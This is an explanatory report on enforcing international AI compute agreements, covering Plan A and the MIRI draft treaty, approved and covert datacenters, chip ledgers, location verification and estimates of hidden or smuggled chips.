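# Approved and Covert AI Datacenters: Telling Violations Apart and Enforcing a Compute Plan

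## What a compute plan controls

A compute plan is a set of rules that limits AI development by controlling the chips and datacenters it needs. "Compute" means computing power. The two plans described here centre on a deal between the United States and China, the countries with the strongest AI industries. Both plans assume that neither government would trust the other to comply, so they rely heavily on verification, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines as checking that all parties follow the rules they agreed on.

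A government could cheat in a datacenter that inspectors visit or in one they do not know about. The two call for different defences, and an enforcer with limited staff and money has to decide which to worry about more.

### Chips, FLOP and H100-equivalents

Companies build and run AI models on AI chips, which are processors specialised for the many multiplications that a neural network requires. A large datacenter holds many thousands of these chips, wired together to share one job. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips, but it sells several generations, and Google and Huawei design their own, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 chip. A chip that computes twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The research group Epoch AI uses this unit by default (*AI Chip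 Users Documentation*), as do both plans described below.

The most exact definition of an H100e comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The draft sets one H100e at 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The unit leaves out memory, which also affects how well a chip trains models, but the researchers judge that speed matters more. The unit fits training best, though AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* also treats it as a strong proxy for inference.

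Training makes or changes a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, and post-training modifies an existing model. Developers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

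An enforcer who keeps unauthorized developers from using large clusters makes their large training runs very slow, even without seeing any code. Scher and colleagues assume that chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and run at half their theoretical maximum speed, so one H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) would take one chip about 32 years, 16 chips two years, and 10,000 chips a little over a day. Frontier runs are larger still. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, and a run of that size would take 10,000 H100s nearly four months.

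### Why chips are the point of control

AI improves through more compute and through better algorithms, and an algorithm can be sent in an email. Regulators might prefer to limit what models can do, but Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. An enforcer can measure compute in advance and use it as a proxy for those abilities.

The supply of AI chips also depends on very few companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, a figure that also appears in the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Scher and colleagues add that most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on the chips,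 and two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. This memory and the specialised circuits for matrix multiplication make AI chips easy to distinguish from phone chips made in the same factory. AI chips typically last only a few years, so an owner who loses access to new ones falls behind fairly soon.

Large AI projects also need a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a hypothetical American national project with 27 million H100e would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimates that the whole American AI sector will need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Sites that draw power on this scale need substations, cooling plant and a lot of land. Scher and colleagues think a datacenter with 100,000 chips is easy to find and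 one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and they expect datacenters with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

Control over chips becomes less effective as algorithms improve, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Over three years the reduction is 27-fold, so a fixed limit on FLOP would permit steadily more capable models, and monitoring would have to cover ever smaller clusters and eventually ordinary computers. That point still looks some way off. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run spread across separate locations reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and even that run used specialized AI chips. The same essay cites an estimate that training one frontier model on consumer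 hardware would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could commandeer in secret.

### Plan A: a rising ceiling

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its earlier scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. *AI 2040* is a year-by-year story in which governments make good choices, with supplements on how each policy would work. The group describes it as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction." In the post announcing it, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) explain that the title refers to the year superintelligence arrives in the story, after action by the American and Chinese governments delays it from 2030.

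The two governments reach their deal in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the project, describes how it works. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips. They locate existing chips, mostly from customer records and the size of the big sites, and expect to find nearly all of them. Then they move all the chips they find into licensed datacenters, which the group calls "whitesites", where each side's auditors can inspect what the other is doing.

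Inside those datacenters, existing companies still train models and sell access to them, under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to help make anything stronger safe. Developers have to publish their research so that companies elsewhere can catch up and outsiders can see what is going on.

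Plan A argues against waiting indefinitely, partly because of cheating. Any chips a country has hidden keep working throughout the deal, so a secret project could get further the longer the deal lasts. Treaties can also collapse, and better algorithms keep reducing the hardware a cheat would need. For these reasons, the AI Futures Project leans towards a schedule of a decade or two.

### The MIRI draft: a halt

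Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025. They think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods could kill everyone, and they want development to stop until that danger has passed, potentially for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, on which each has a veto, and a technical body that handles inspections. The draft limits training runs by size:

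| Training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring; listed techniques only | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than two years |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than ten weeks |

The separate limit on post-training covers models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so the agreement cannot stop people from using them, but it can stop large-scale post-training. The commentary differs slightly from the treaty text on the middle band, describing reporting without approval where the text requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

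A second rule is that any group of chips with more than 16 H100e must be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as a group if they share a location, work together on a job, or are in machines connected by links that carry more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside datacenters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would exceed this limit. Anyone who stayed just under it would need those two years to reach the banned size.

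These limits are tight. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24, both above the limit. The frontier runs that Epoch AI projected for 2026 exceed it at least a hundredfold. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. They also expect models trained at the limit to become more capable as methods improve, so the draft bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence, which is probably its most controversial provision. Inference on existing models could continue under monitoring, and the technical body could exempt uses such as medical systems and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, imposing costs on industry,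 risking leaks of sensitive information during inspections and opening some paths to authoritarian abuse.

### What each government would have to do

Under Plan A, a national government registers and inspects the factories that make AI chips, the customers who buy them and the datacenters that house them. Owners need permission to resell chips. Datacenters must be highly secure against hacking. Operators of those that train models must also enter basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database and prove that they are running the code they claim to run. Eventually the chips would carry software that lets either the US or the Chinese government halt them. Astral Codex Ten compares these rules to US regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections. Owners of laptops and phones would notice no change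 unless production of consumer hardware roughly doubled.

The MIRI draft gives each government 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100e on its territory, bring it into a declared facility and send the technical body a register with the location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips. The government must update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any chips, it must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Factories must stop making AI chips if inspectors cannot track the output. Private owners may keep their chips, and large datacenters can stay where they are, but smaller holdings may have to move into bigger sites, with their owners connecting remotely.

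In either case, the register has to cover owners as well as AI developers, because they are often different companies. Cloud providers own nearly all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI. A government that asked only the developers would learn who trains models but not where every chip is.

Both plans are proposals. As of December 2026 no such regime is in force, although a few existing laws touch on parts of one. Scher and colleagues say the political will is missing, and Astral Codex Ten expects nobody to adopt Plan A soon. Research on the diplomacy is still exploratory. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), by American, Chinese and European researchers, examines what cooperation between the two countries might be possible. The equipment for checking what chips compute is also unfinished. David (in Somerville),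 a self-described non-expert, concludes in the 2026 survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean switching datacenters off and relying on inspectors and satellites.

### Approved and covert datacenters

An approved datacenter is a registered site that may hold AI chips on condition that inspectors can check it. Plan A's whitesites and the MIRI draft's declared facilities are examples. The enforcer knows the address, has a list of the chips and can send people to count them. The operator can still break the rules, for example by passing off a banned training run as ordinary inference or by secretly removing chips. Its government can also openly withdraw from the plan, expel the inspectors and use the chips as it likes. If either plan worked, nearly all the world's AI chips would be in approved datacenters,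 so a violation there could be very large.

A covert datacenter holds AI chips that its operator hides from the enforcer. It would probably be much smaller than an approved one, because large sites are hard to hide, but no inspector would be watching what it ran. A site can also be unknown without being covert. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* describes Epoch AI's attempt to map American sites from satellite images and public records. Epoch AI warns that it will miss some obscure sites, and that the many datacenters under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute, though their owners may be hiding nothing. The MIRI draft also allows groups of up to 16 H100e outside its declared facilities. Unmonitored compute, meaning everything outside approved datacenters, therefore includes more than covert compute, and an enforcer who finds chips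 missing from its records cannot tell at first whether someone is hiding them. People also disagree about how far a covert project could get. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project calls its modelling of covert projects a best guess and reports that many of its own team members had different intuitions about them.

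## Sorting a suspected breach

An enforcer usually starts with partial evidence, such as a chip count that comes up short or a warehouse that draws far too much electricity, and has to work out what caused it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) divides the possibilities into unauthorised development, such as a training run above a FLOP limit or without a licence, and unauthorised datacenters, which exceed a limit on computing capacity or networking. A banned run in a hidden building would be both. The enforcer also needs to know whom to contact and how much cooperation to expect.

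### Five questions

Five questions do most of the sorting. They run roughly from the easiest to answer to the hardest:

1. Is the chip in the ledger, the register that follows every AI chip from the factory to the scrapyard?
2. Is the site on the list of approved datacenters?
3. Do the rules permit the workload, meaning the computations that the chips run?
4. Is the operator hiding the chips or what they do?
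5. Is a company responsible, or a state?

Suppose police find three servers with eight H100s each in a warehouse. Scher and colleagues use a group of this size as an example of what would need monitoring under the MIRI draft, since 24 H100e exceeds the limit of 16. The warehouse is not an approved datacenter, so its owner is already in breach, whatever the chips were doing. The police then look up the serial numbers. If the chips are in the ledger, the police can start asking questions where the chips should have been. If they are not, the problem is probably bigger, because whoever keeps the ledger may have missed other chips from the same seller.

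The workload still affects how urgent the case is. Chips that run a chatbot for a few customers are less alarming than chips that train a new model. Under the MIRI draft, if a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, governments are to assume that it was trying to build superintelligence, so the enforcer doesn't have to argue about the purpose of the training.

A datacenter is covert if its owner conceals it. A start-up that bought servers in its own name and had never heard of the registration rule has broken the plan, but it will probably answer a letter, whereas an owner who bought through a shell company and disguised the power bill will not. Intent can take months to establish, so the enforcer may have to act on what it already knows before it can tell whether the owner meant to hide the datacenter.

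A suspected breach goes to the police if a company is responsible and to diplomats if a state is. To tell which, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations, since they should notice one on their own premises or territory sooner than a foreign inspector would. If they report a customer, suspicion falls on the customer; if they keep quiet, it falls on them. This seems a reasonable default but fairly weak proof, because a government that expected discovery could report its own contractor first, and an honest provider could miss a violation.

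### Four things to verify

Baker and colleagues instead ask what an honest party would have to show. They call the inspected party the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. Harack, Trager and colleagues use the same terms in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) and add that some agreements require each state to be both.

In the scheme that Baker and colleagues published in July 2025, the prover declares its large clusters and what it used them for, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. The verifier then pursues four goals:

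1. Check that the declared uses really happened as declared. A developer might describe a different training run from the one it carried out.
2. Check that the declared uses obey the rules. A developer might honestly report training data that contain forbidden biological sequences, or deploy a model openly and hope that nobody notices the missing approval.
3. Check that the declared clusters had no other large uses.
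4. Check that no undeclared large clusters exist.

If all four hold, nobody has used large-scale compute to break the rules. In practice, the verifier will be only fairly confident of each.

The first three goals concern chips whose location the verifier already knows, so inspectors can pursue them at approved datacenters. Only the fourth, finding undeclared clusters, concerns covert datacenters. As Baker and colleagues point out, a cheat needs to defeat only one of the four checks and will choose the one least likely to catch it, so the whole scheme is about as good as its weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 40 percent of hidden clusters, a rational cheat would hide a cluster and face a 40 percent chance of discovery.

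"Large" in this scheme means thousands of high-end chips working for several months, so 500 H100s in a barn would not count. Yet at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, those chips would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, the most the MIRI draft allows, in a little over three weeks. The same barn could therefore be a serious breach of one plan and too small to pursue under another.

### Correct and complete

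Baker and colleagues adapted their goals from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the standard inspection agreement, a state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check that the declaration is correct, meaning that the material is there and still in peaceful use, and complete, meaning that the state left nothing out. For about twenty years inspectors concentrated on declared material, until they uncovered Iraq's hidden programme in 1991. The IAEA then spent several years working out how to check completeness, and in May 1997 its board approved a model for an additional protocol, under which states give inspectors more information and access to more places.

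The IAEA still draws separate conclusions about whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. In 2024, 137 states had both the standard agreement and the additional protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could vouch only for the declared material, because it had not finished evaluating whether they had any more. This suggests that completeness takes much longer to establish than correctness, even for inspectors with extra powers and decades of practice, which the inspectors of a compute plan would not have.

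The nuclear distinction between correct and complete declarations does not match neatly with the one between approved and covert datacenters. An operator can have every chip present at every count and still use some of them for a training run it never declared. Baker and colleagues treat that omission as an incomplete declaration, just like a hidden cluster, so inspectors have to check completeness inside approved datacenters too. A declaration can also be correct and complete but describe a forbidden use, so the scheme needs a separate check that declared uses obey the rules.

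### Open withdrawal

All of these checks apply to a state that wants to look compliant, but a state could also withdraw openly. Nuclear analysts distinguish "breakout", in which a state openly uses its declared facilities to make a bomb before anyone can stop it, from "sneakout", in which it builds secret ones. Open withdrawal is the compute version of breakout. It needs its own category because inspectors may have nothing to detect, since every declaration could be correct and complete until the day the government expels them.

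Nuclear agreements have broken down or lapsed before. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea, a former member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, acquired nuclear weapons. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, which was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years.

Open withdrawal is so serious because of the amount of compute involved. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, and its plan allows for a rival that has hidden the other 1.5 percent. On those figures, a state's approved datacenters would hold about 65 times as much compute as its covert ones. A single approved site with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under twelve days, so other governments would have very little time to respond.

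A state can also withdraw gradually. In November 2025, the IAEA's director general told its board that Iran was admitting inspectors to almost all the facilities unaffected by the June military attacks, but had not yet reported on the affected ones or the material in them. A government could similarly keep nine datacenters open to inspectors and close a tenth for repairs. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a breach. Without such a rule, the enforcer would have to prove what was happening in a building it could not enter.

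### Seven cases

The table applies the five questions to cases an enforcer might face. The last column names whoever is best placed to act first, which often depends on whether the host government is a suspect.

| Case | Category | Evidence that decides it | Who acts first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden run at an approved datacenter | Approved-site breach | What the chips computed, compared with what the operator declared | The host government, which halts the run |
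| Chips missing from an approved datacenter | Approved-site breach; also covert once someone runs them in secret elsewhere | A count against the ledger, and camera footage | Inspectors at the site |
| Cluster whose owner forgot to register it | Unmonitored but not covert | Purchase and power records in the owner's real name | The national regulator |
| Many small sites linked together | Covert if the operator hides the link | Common control and a shared workload | Police and intelligence agencies in the host country |
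| Compute rented abroad | Approved-site breach if the host has joined the plan; otherwise unmonitored | The cloud provider's customer and payment records | The cloud provider, then the host government |
| State programme that claims a military exemption | No breach if the plan allows it; otherwise an approved-site breach or a covert site | The text of the plan, then an inspection | Other governments |
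| Open withdrawal | A category of its own | The state's conduct towards inspectors | Other governments |

A forbidden run at an approved datacenter is the most straightforward case. Under the MIRI draft, a government that discovers a run above the limits must halt it and report it to the technical body, and the run can resume only with that body's approval. Anyone who plans a run above 10^22 FLOP must show inspectors all the code and data beforehand, so inspectors would often have a record to compare with the suspect run. A developer could still disguise the run as something else, and the technology that monitors workloads would have to detect that.

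Missing chips are easier to notice than to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors count the chips in each datacenter and set up security cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips stay where they are. The MIRI draft requires notice and approval for every move, so if chips are missing from a rack without explanation, that is a breach even if they turn out to have been thrown away on site. Until someone finds them, the enforcer also has to treat the case as a possible covert datacenter.

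Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and domestic police to look for chips together. Many of the unregistered clusters found this way would presumably belong to people with nothing to hide, so the classification of a breach depends largely on what the owner does next. An owner who registers late was careless, but one who moves the servers overnight after receiving a warning is now running a covert datacenter.

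Small linked sites are harder to judge because each may be legal on its own. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each would have 1,600 between them, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if the distance between sites didn't slow training. Under the MIRI draft, they still count as one group if they share a job. The draft also covers any set of chips with more memory than 16 H100s, a rule meant to hinder this kind of distributed training. Baker and colleagues likewise treat scattered chips as one cluster if a single entity controls them. How much this case matters depends on how well distributed training works. Harack and colleagues assume it will lose very little efficiency, but they call this assumption deliberately pessimistic, and actual distributed runs have so far been tiny by frontier standards.

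How to classify a suspected breach on compute rented abroad depends on whether the plan covers the datacenter. If it does, the operator has to declare its large users, and a customer who lies about a workload commits an ordinary approved-site breach. If the host country has stayed out of the plan, inspectors have no right to ask about users or workloads. Baker and colleagues therefore want commitments from every state that hosts large-scale AI compute, and suggest export controls to keep the hardware in cooperative countries. The MIRI draft goes further and would deny non-members any AI chips that could be used without supervision to help develop superintelligence. Either approach would take time to affect chips that are already abroad.

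Whether military use of AI compute counts as a breach depends first on how the agreement is written. The training limits in the MIRI draft bind governments as well as companies, and none of its named exemptions is for military use. The head of the technical body could exempt other activities that seem safe, but the United States and China could each veto an addition. By contrast, nuclear inspection agreements let a state withdraw material for certain military uses, though only by arrangement with the IAEA. If a compute plan let governments exempt themselves, an unknown amount of computing could fall outside its limits without any breach.

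If the plan has no such exemption, other governments will want to see inside. The usual tool is a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to an undeclared site. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council approves these inspections, so the United States or China could apparently veto one on its own territory. The draft relies partly on each side's independent intelligence to make up for this.

Even a successful visit may leave questions open. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran after visits in 2019 and 2020, and in June 2025 it was still seeking an explanation. Chips leave no comparable residue, so inspectors would probably find less if they arrived after the chips had been removed.

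### Where approved and covert breaches mix

A covert cluster can be inside an approved datacenter. Baker and colleagues separate the search for standalone undeclared clusters from the search for those in buildings the verifier already knows about. An operator might declare four halls and secretly fill a fifth. The building has a permit, and its power lines and cooling plant look normal, so satellite images would help little. Inspectors who walk every corridor would have a much better chance of finding the cluster, so the staff who check approved sites also do some of the searching for covert clusters.

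Approved datacenters can also supply covert ones with chips and experienced staff, and a hidden project could gain a good deal from stolen model weights or leaked training methods. Tighter control of approved sites would then slow such a project even if the enforcer had not found it.

A cheat might instead split a violation into parts that each look too small to matter, running some of the work in the unrecorded hours of approved chips and the rest at a hidden site. Baker and colleagues suggest lowering the thresholds to counter this. If a plan is meant to catch any misuse of 4,000 chips, the verifier would look for 2,000 in declared uses and 2,000 in undeclared ones, then halve the figure again for each of the four goals. Lower thresholds cause more false alarms, because many checks rely on samples and estimates, and small violations are hard to distinguish from statistical noise.

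Some findings will fit several categories for weeks. Baker and colleagues list responses for these cases, from least to most burdensome: ask for clarification, investigate the specific point, demand more intrusive checks, demand a temporary pause of the cluster, and impose partial penalties. The enforcer can use any of them before it knows who was hiding what. But a pause is expensive for an innocent operator, and it only stops chips that the enforcer has already found. If the missing chips are in an unknown building, the enforcer can pause the datacenter they came from, but the covert one will keep running.

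## Counting the chips and estimating how many are missing

To estimate how many chips are missing, an enforcer must know how many there should be. Under a compute plan, it would use the chip ledger to add up the chips that factories made, then subtract the ones inspectors can find. The difference could be due to a bookkeeping error or a covert datacenter.

### Why count before searching

The main reason to start with the chips is that they must have come from one of a few factories, while a covert datacenter could be in almost any large building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also from MIRI, calls chips "the fundamental substrate of AI development" and notes that inspectors could start counting them at known datacenters immediately, without new technology, if governments let them in. A count also gives searchers some idea of what to look for, since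 500 missing chips would fit in a back room, while 500,000 would need a large power supply.

Counting chips building by building captures much less of the total than counting them from sales. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assembled public data on more than 500 large AI systems around the world and estimated that they made up only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity. Using sales-based counts, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, with Google alone holding a quarter, the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. A government could therefore find most of the world's chips by writing to these five companies.

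Counting the remaining 30 percent would take most of the work. Its owners include businesses that buy their own servers and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. It also includes government-supported "sovereign AI" projects, which made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. According to Epoch AI, companies rather than states seem to own most of these projects, so an analyst could count the same chips twice, once under the country and once under the company.

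Analysts can check a supply count against demand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips China could have obtained by any means, and a companion article works backwards from the compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models. If the second figure were well above the first, the count would probably be missing some chips.

### Building the ledger

The ledger has to start inside the factory. A chipmaker prints several dozen large AI chips on each silicon wafer, and some fail testing. Inspectors need to know how many wafers went in and how many chips passed. They also need to see the chips that failed, because otherwise an insider could write off working chips as scrap. Each good chip gets a serial number and is tracked in the ledger by that number from then on.

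Sales are harder to follow than production. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers such as Supermicro and Dell, which sell complete machines to cloud companies or distributors, so Nvidia's customer list often doesn't include the final owner. Both the seller and the buyer would need to report every sale to the ledger. If a seller reports 1,000 chips shipped and the buyer reports 900 received, somebody has to explain the other 100. When the chips reach a datacenter, inspectors compare the serial numbers in the racks with the ones on file.

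A chip count needs to track retirements as carefully as sales, because an owner could easily hide a chip by claiming to have thrown it away. The MIRI draft therefore requires inspectors to certify the destruction of broken chips.

Companies already do some of this checking for commercial reasons. At a session recorded in *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, engineers from Google and Microsoft explained that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic and cannot do it alone. A ledger could build on those checks, though companies want to avoid counterfeit chips, while a government wants to know where the real ones went.

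For chips sold before the plan began, the enforcer has to reconstruct the ledger from customer records and site visits. One visit may not be enough to account for the chips. A broker in China arranged a $120 million order, large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled. Servers can be moved after an inspection, so inspectors have to return or leave cameras in place.

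### Location checks

Between visits, an enforcer could use the chips themselves to check where they are. The usual proposal works as follows:

1. The manufacturer stores a private key, a secret number unique to that chip, in the hardware. The ledger holds a matching public key.
2. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
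4. The server uses the public key to confirm which chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server sends a message to a chip and the reply arrives 10 milliseconds later, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

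The private key is the weak point, because anyone who extracts it can copy it to an ordinary computer near the server, which will then send correct replies on time while the chip runs somewhere else. One such computer could stand in for thousands of chips. An attacker with a good laboratory might get a key by taking the chip apart, but repeating this for 100,000 chips would be slow and would probably ruin many of them. A software flaw that exposed the key on every chip of the same model would be much worse, as would a break-in at a manufacturer that had kept copies of the keys. States are better able than smugglers to attempt any of these attacks.

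Location checks also suit export controls better than they suit a compute plan. A radius of a few hundred kilometres is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but a state cheating on a compute plan would probably hide chips on its own territory, perhaps an hour's drive from the approved datacenter they came from. If it also disconnected them from the network, the enforcer would know only that some chips had stopped replying, and would have to send someone to find out whether they were broken, switched off or gone.

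American policymakers increasingly see these checks as a good way to detect smuggling, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview about a study of the checks' limits by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed requiring buyers to show that their chips are not in China before they can import any (CNAS, 2025). OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* describes a cruder method, in which American authorities secretly put tracking devices in some shipments. A hidden tracker doesn't depend on a key inside the chip, but investigators have to suspect the shipment before it leaves.

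### A balance with 200 million H100e

In Plan A's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. The table shows how the accounts might look at that scale. Its figures are invented, and the errors are fairly optimistic.

| Entry | Million H100e | Likely error (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made in total | 215 | ±1.1 |
| Retired and destroyed | 15 | ±1.5 |
| Should still exist | 200 | |
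| Counted in approved datacenters | 197 | ±0.5 |
| In small groups that the plan permits | 1 | ±0.5 |
| Unaccounted for | 2 | ±2 |

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 2 million chips. That is 1 percent of the chips that should exist, which would be impressive for a worldwide census, but it is as large as the gap. The true number of missing chips could easily be zero or 4 million.

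The covert project in Plan A's scenario has about 500,000 H100e, a quarter of that error, so its chips could be missing from the accounts without anyone being able to tell. Distinguishing a gap of 500,000 from zero with the usual 95 percent confidence would require reducing the combined error to about 250,000, or one part in 800.

One spreadsheet error can be larger than the hidden compute an enforcer is looking for. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its estimate of the world's AI chips. It had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category called "Other", which inflated the total by around 1 million H100e, or 5 percent. Its median estimate of all the compute ever smuggled to China, published two weeks later, was only two-thirds as large as that error. Epoch AI works from public information, and a government with access to company records should do better.

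Matching serial numbers would help more than refining the totals, because it produces a list of missing chips, each with a last known owner whom inspectors can visit. Subtracting one large estimate from another gives only a number with a wide margin of error. The list will have gaps for older chips that passed through several resellers. Its accuracy also depends on inspectors noticing if an operator shows them the same servers at two sites or puts real serial numbers on dead chips.

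The accounts can put a ceiling on the number of missing chips. In the example, probably no more than about 6 million H100e are missing, so a hidden project could have at most 3 percent of the world's compute. That rules out a covert rival as large as the approved AI industry. But the ceiling depends on the factory figures. Chips from a secret factory would never enter the first row, so they would not show up as missing. Even a gap of zero could result from false entries that happen to cancel out. To establish that nothing is hidden, an enforcer needs evidence from outside the accounts.

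### How much Plan A expects a state to hide

*Covert AI Projects*, a supplement from the AI Futures Project, estimates what a determined state could hide. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute by the time the deal started, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. That range is an 80 percent interval, and the median is 1.5 million H100e. The main result is quoted in the discussion under *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a follow-up post by one of the plan's authors.

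The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies well and that China runs the diversion well. If the United States enforced the plan poorly, it would miss more. The condition about unambiguous evidence also matters, because American analysts might notice a suspicious shortfall without being able to prove anything. A reply under the post adds that the 1.5 million is what the project starts with, before any losses to later detection.

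On a world total of 200 million H100e, these estimates compare as follows with the 98.5 percent of chips that governments could find according to Astral Codex Ten:

| Estimate | Share of world compute | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low end of the interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
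| Chips left over if governments find 98.5% | 1.5% | 3 million |

The figures are therefore compatible. The 1.5 percent figure is near the top of the interval, so it is best read as a cautious upper figure rather than the expected amount. The scenario is more optimistic because its covert project has only a third of the median.

The supplement measures hidden chips as a share of the world's compute, but Astral Codex Ten concludes that at least 98.5 percent of China's own chips would be in approved datacenters. That doesn't follow if China has only a small part of the world's compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that it had roughly 9 percent at the end of 2025. With the same share of a world total of 200 million H100e, China would have about 18 million, and the median estimate of 1.5 million hidden H100e would be around 8 percent of that. China's approved datacenters would then hold about 11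 times as much compute as its covert ones, not 65 times as much, as the worldwide figure suggests. At the high end of the interval, nearly a sixth of China's chips would be hidden.

The year of preparation also gives the state more opportunity to divert chips than its length suggests. The world's stock has to more than double every year to grow from just over 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 200 million three years later. Over half of the compute that existed when the deal began would therefore have left the factories in the previous twelve months, when the state was already diverting chips and the ledger had not yet opened. An enforcer could reduce this opportunity by starting to record sales well before any deal is expected.

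### Smuggling to China

Export controls offer the best available test of these estimates. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's compute and a third of China's.

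The largest known gap in a company's chip holdings is at Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore with datacenters in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 include many of Nvidia's newer B200 chips and amount to roughly 111,000 H100e. Using a ledger would involve the same subtraction and leave the same uncertainty about where the chips went. Epoch AI's model allows that none of them may have reached China.

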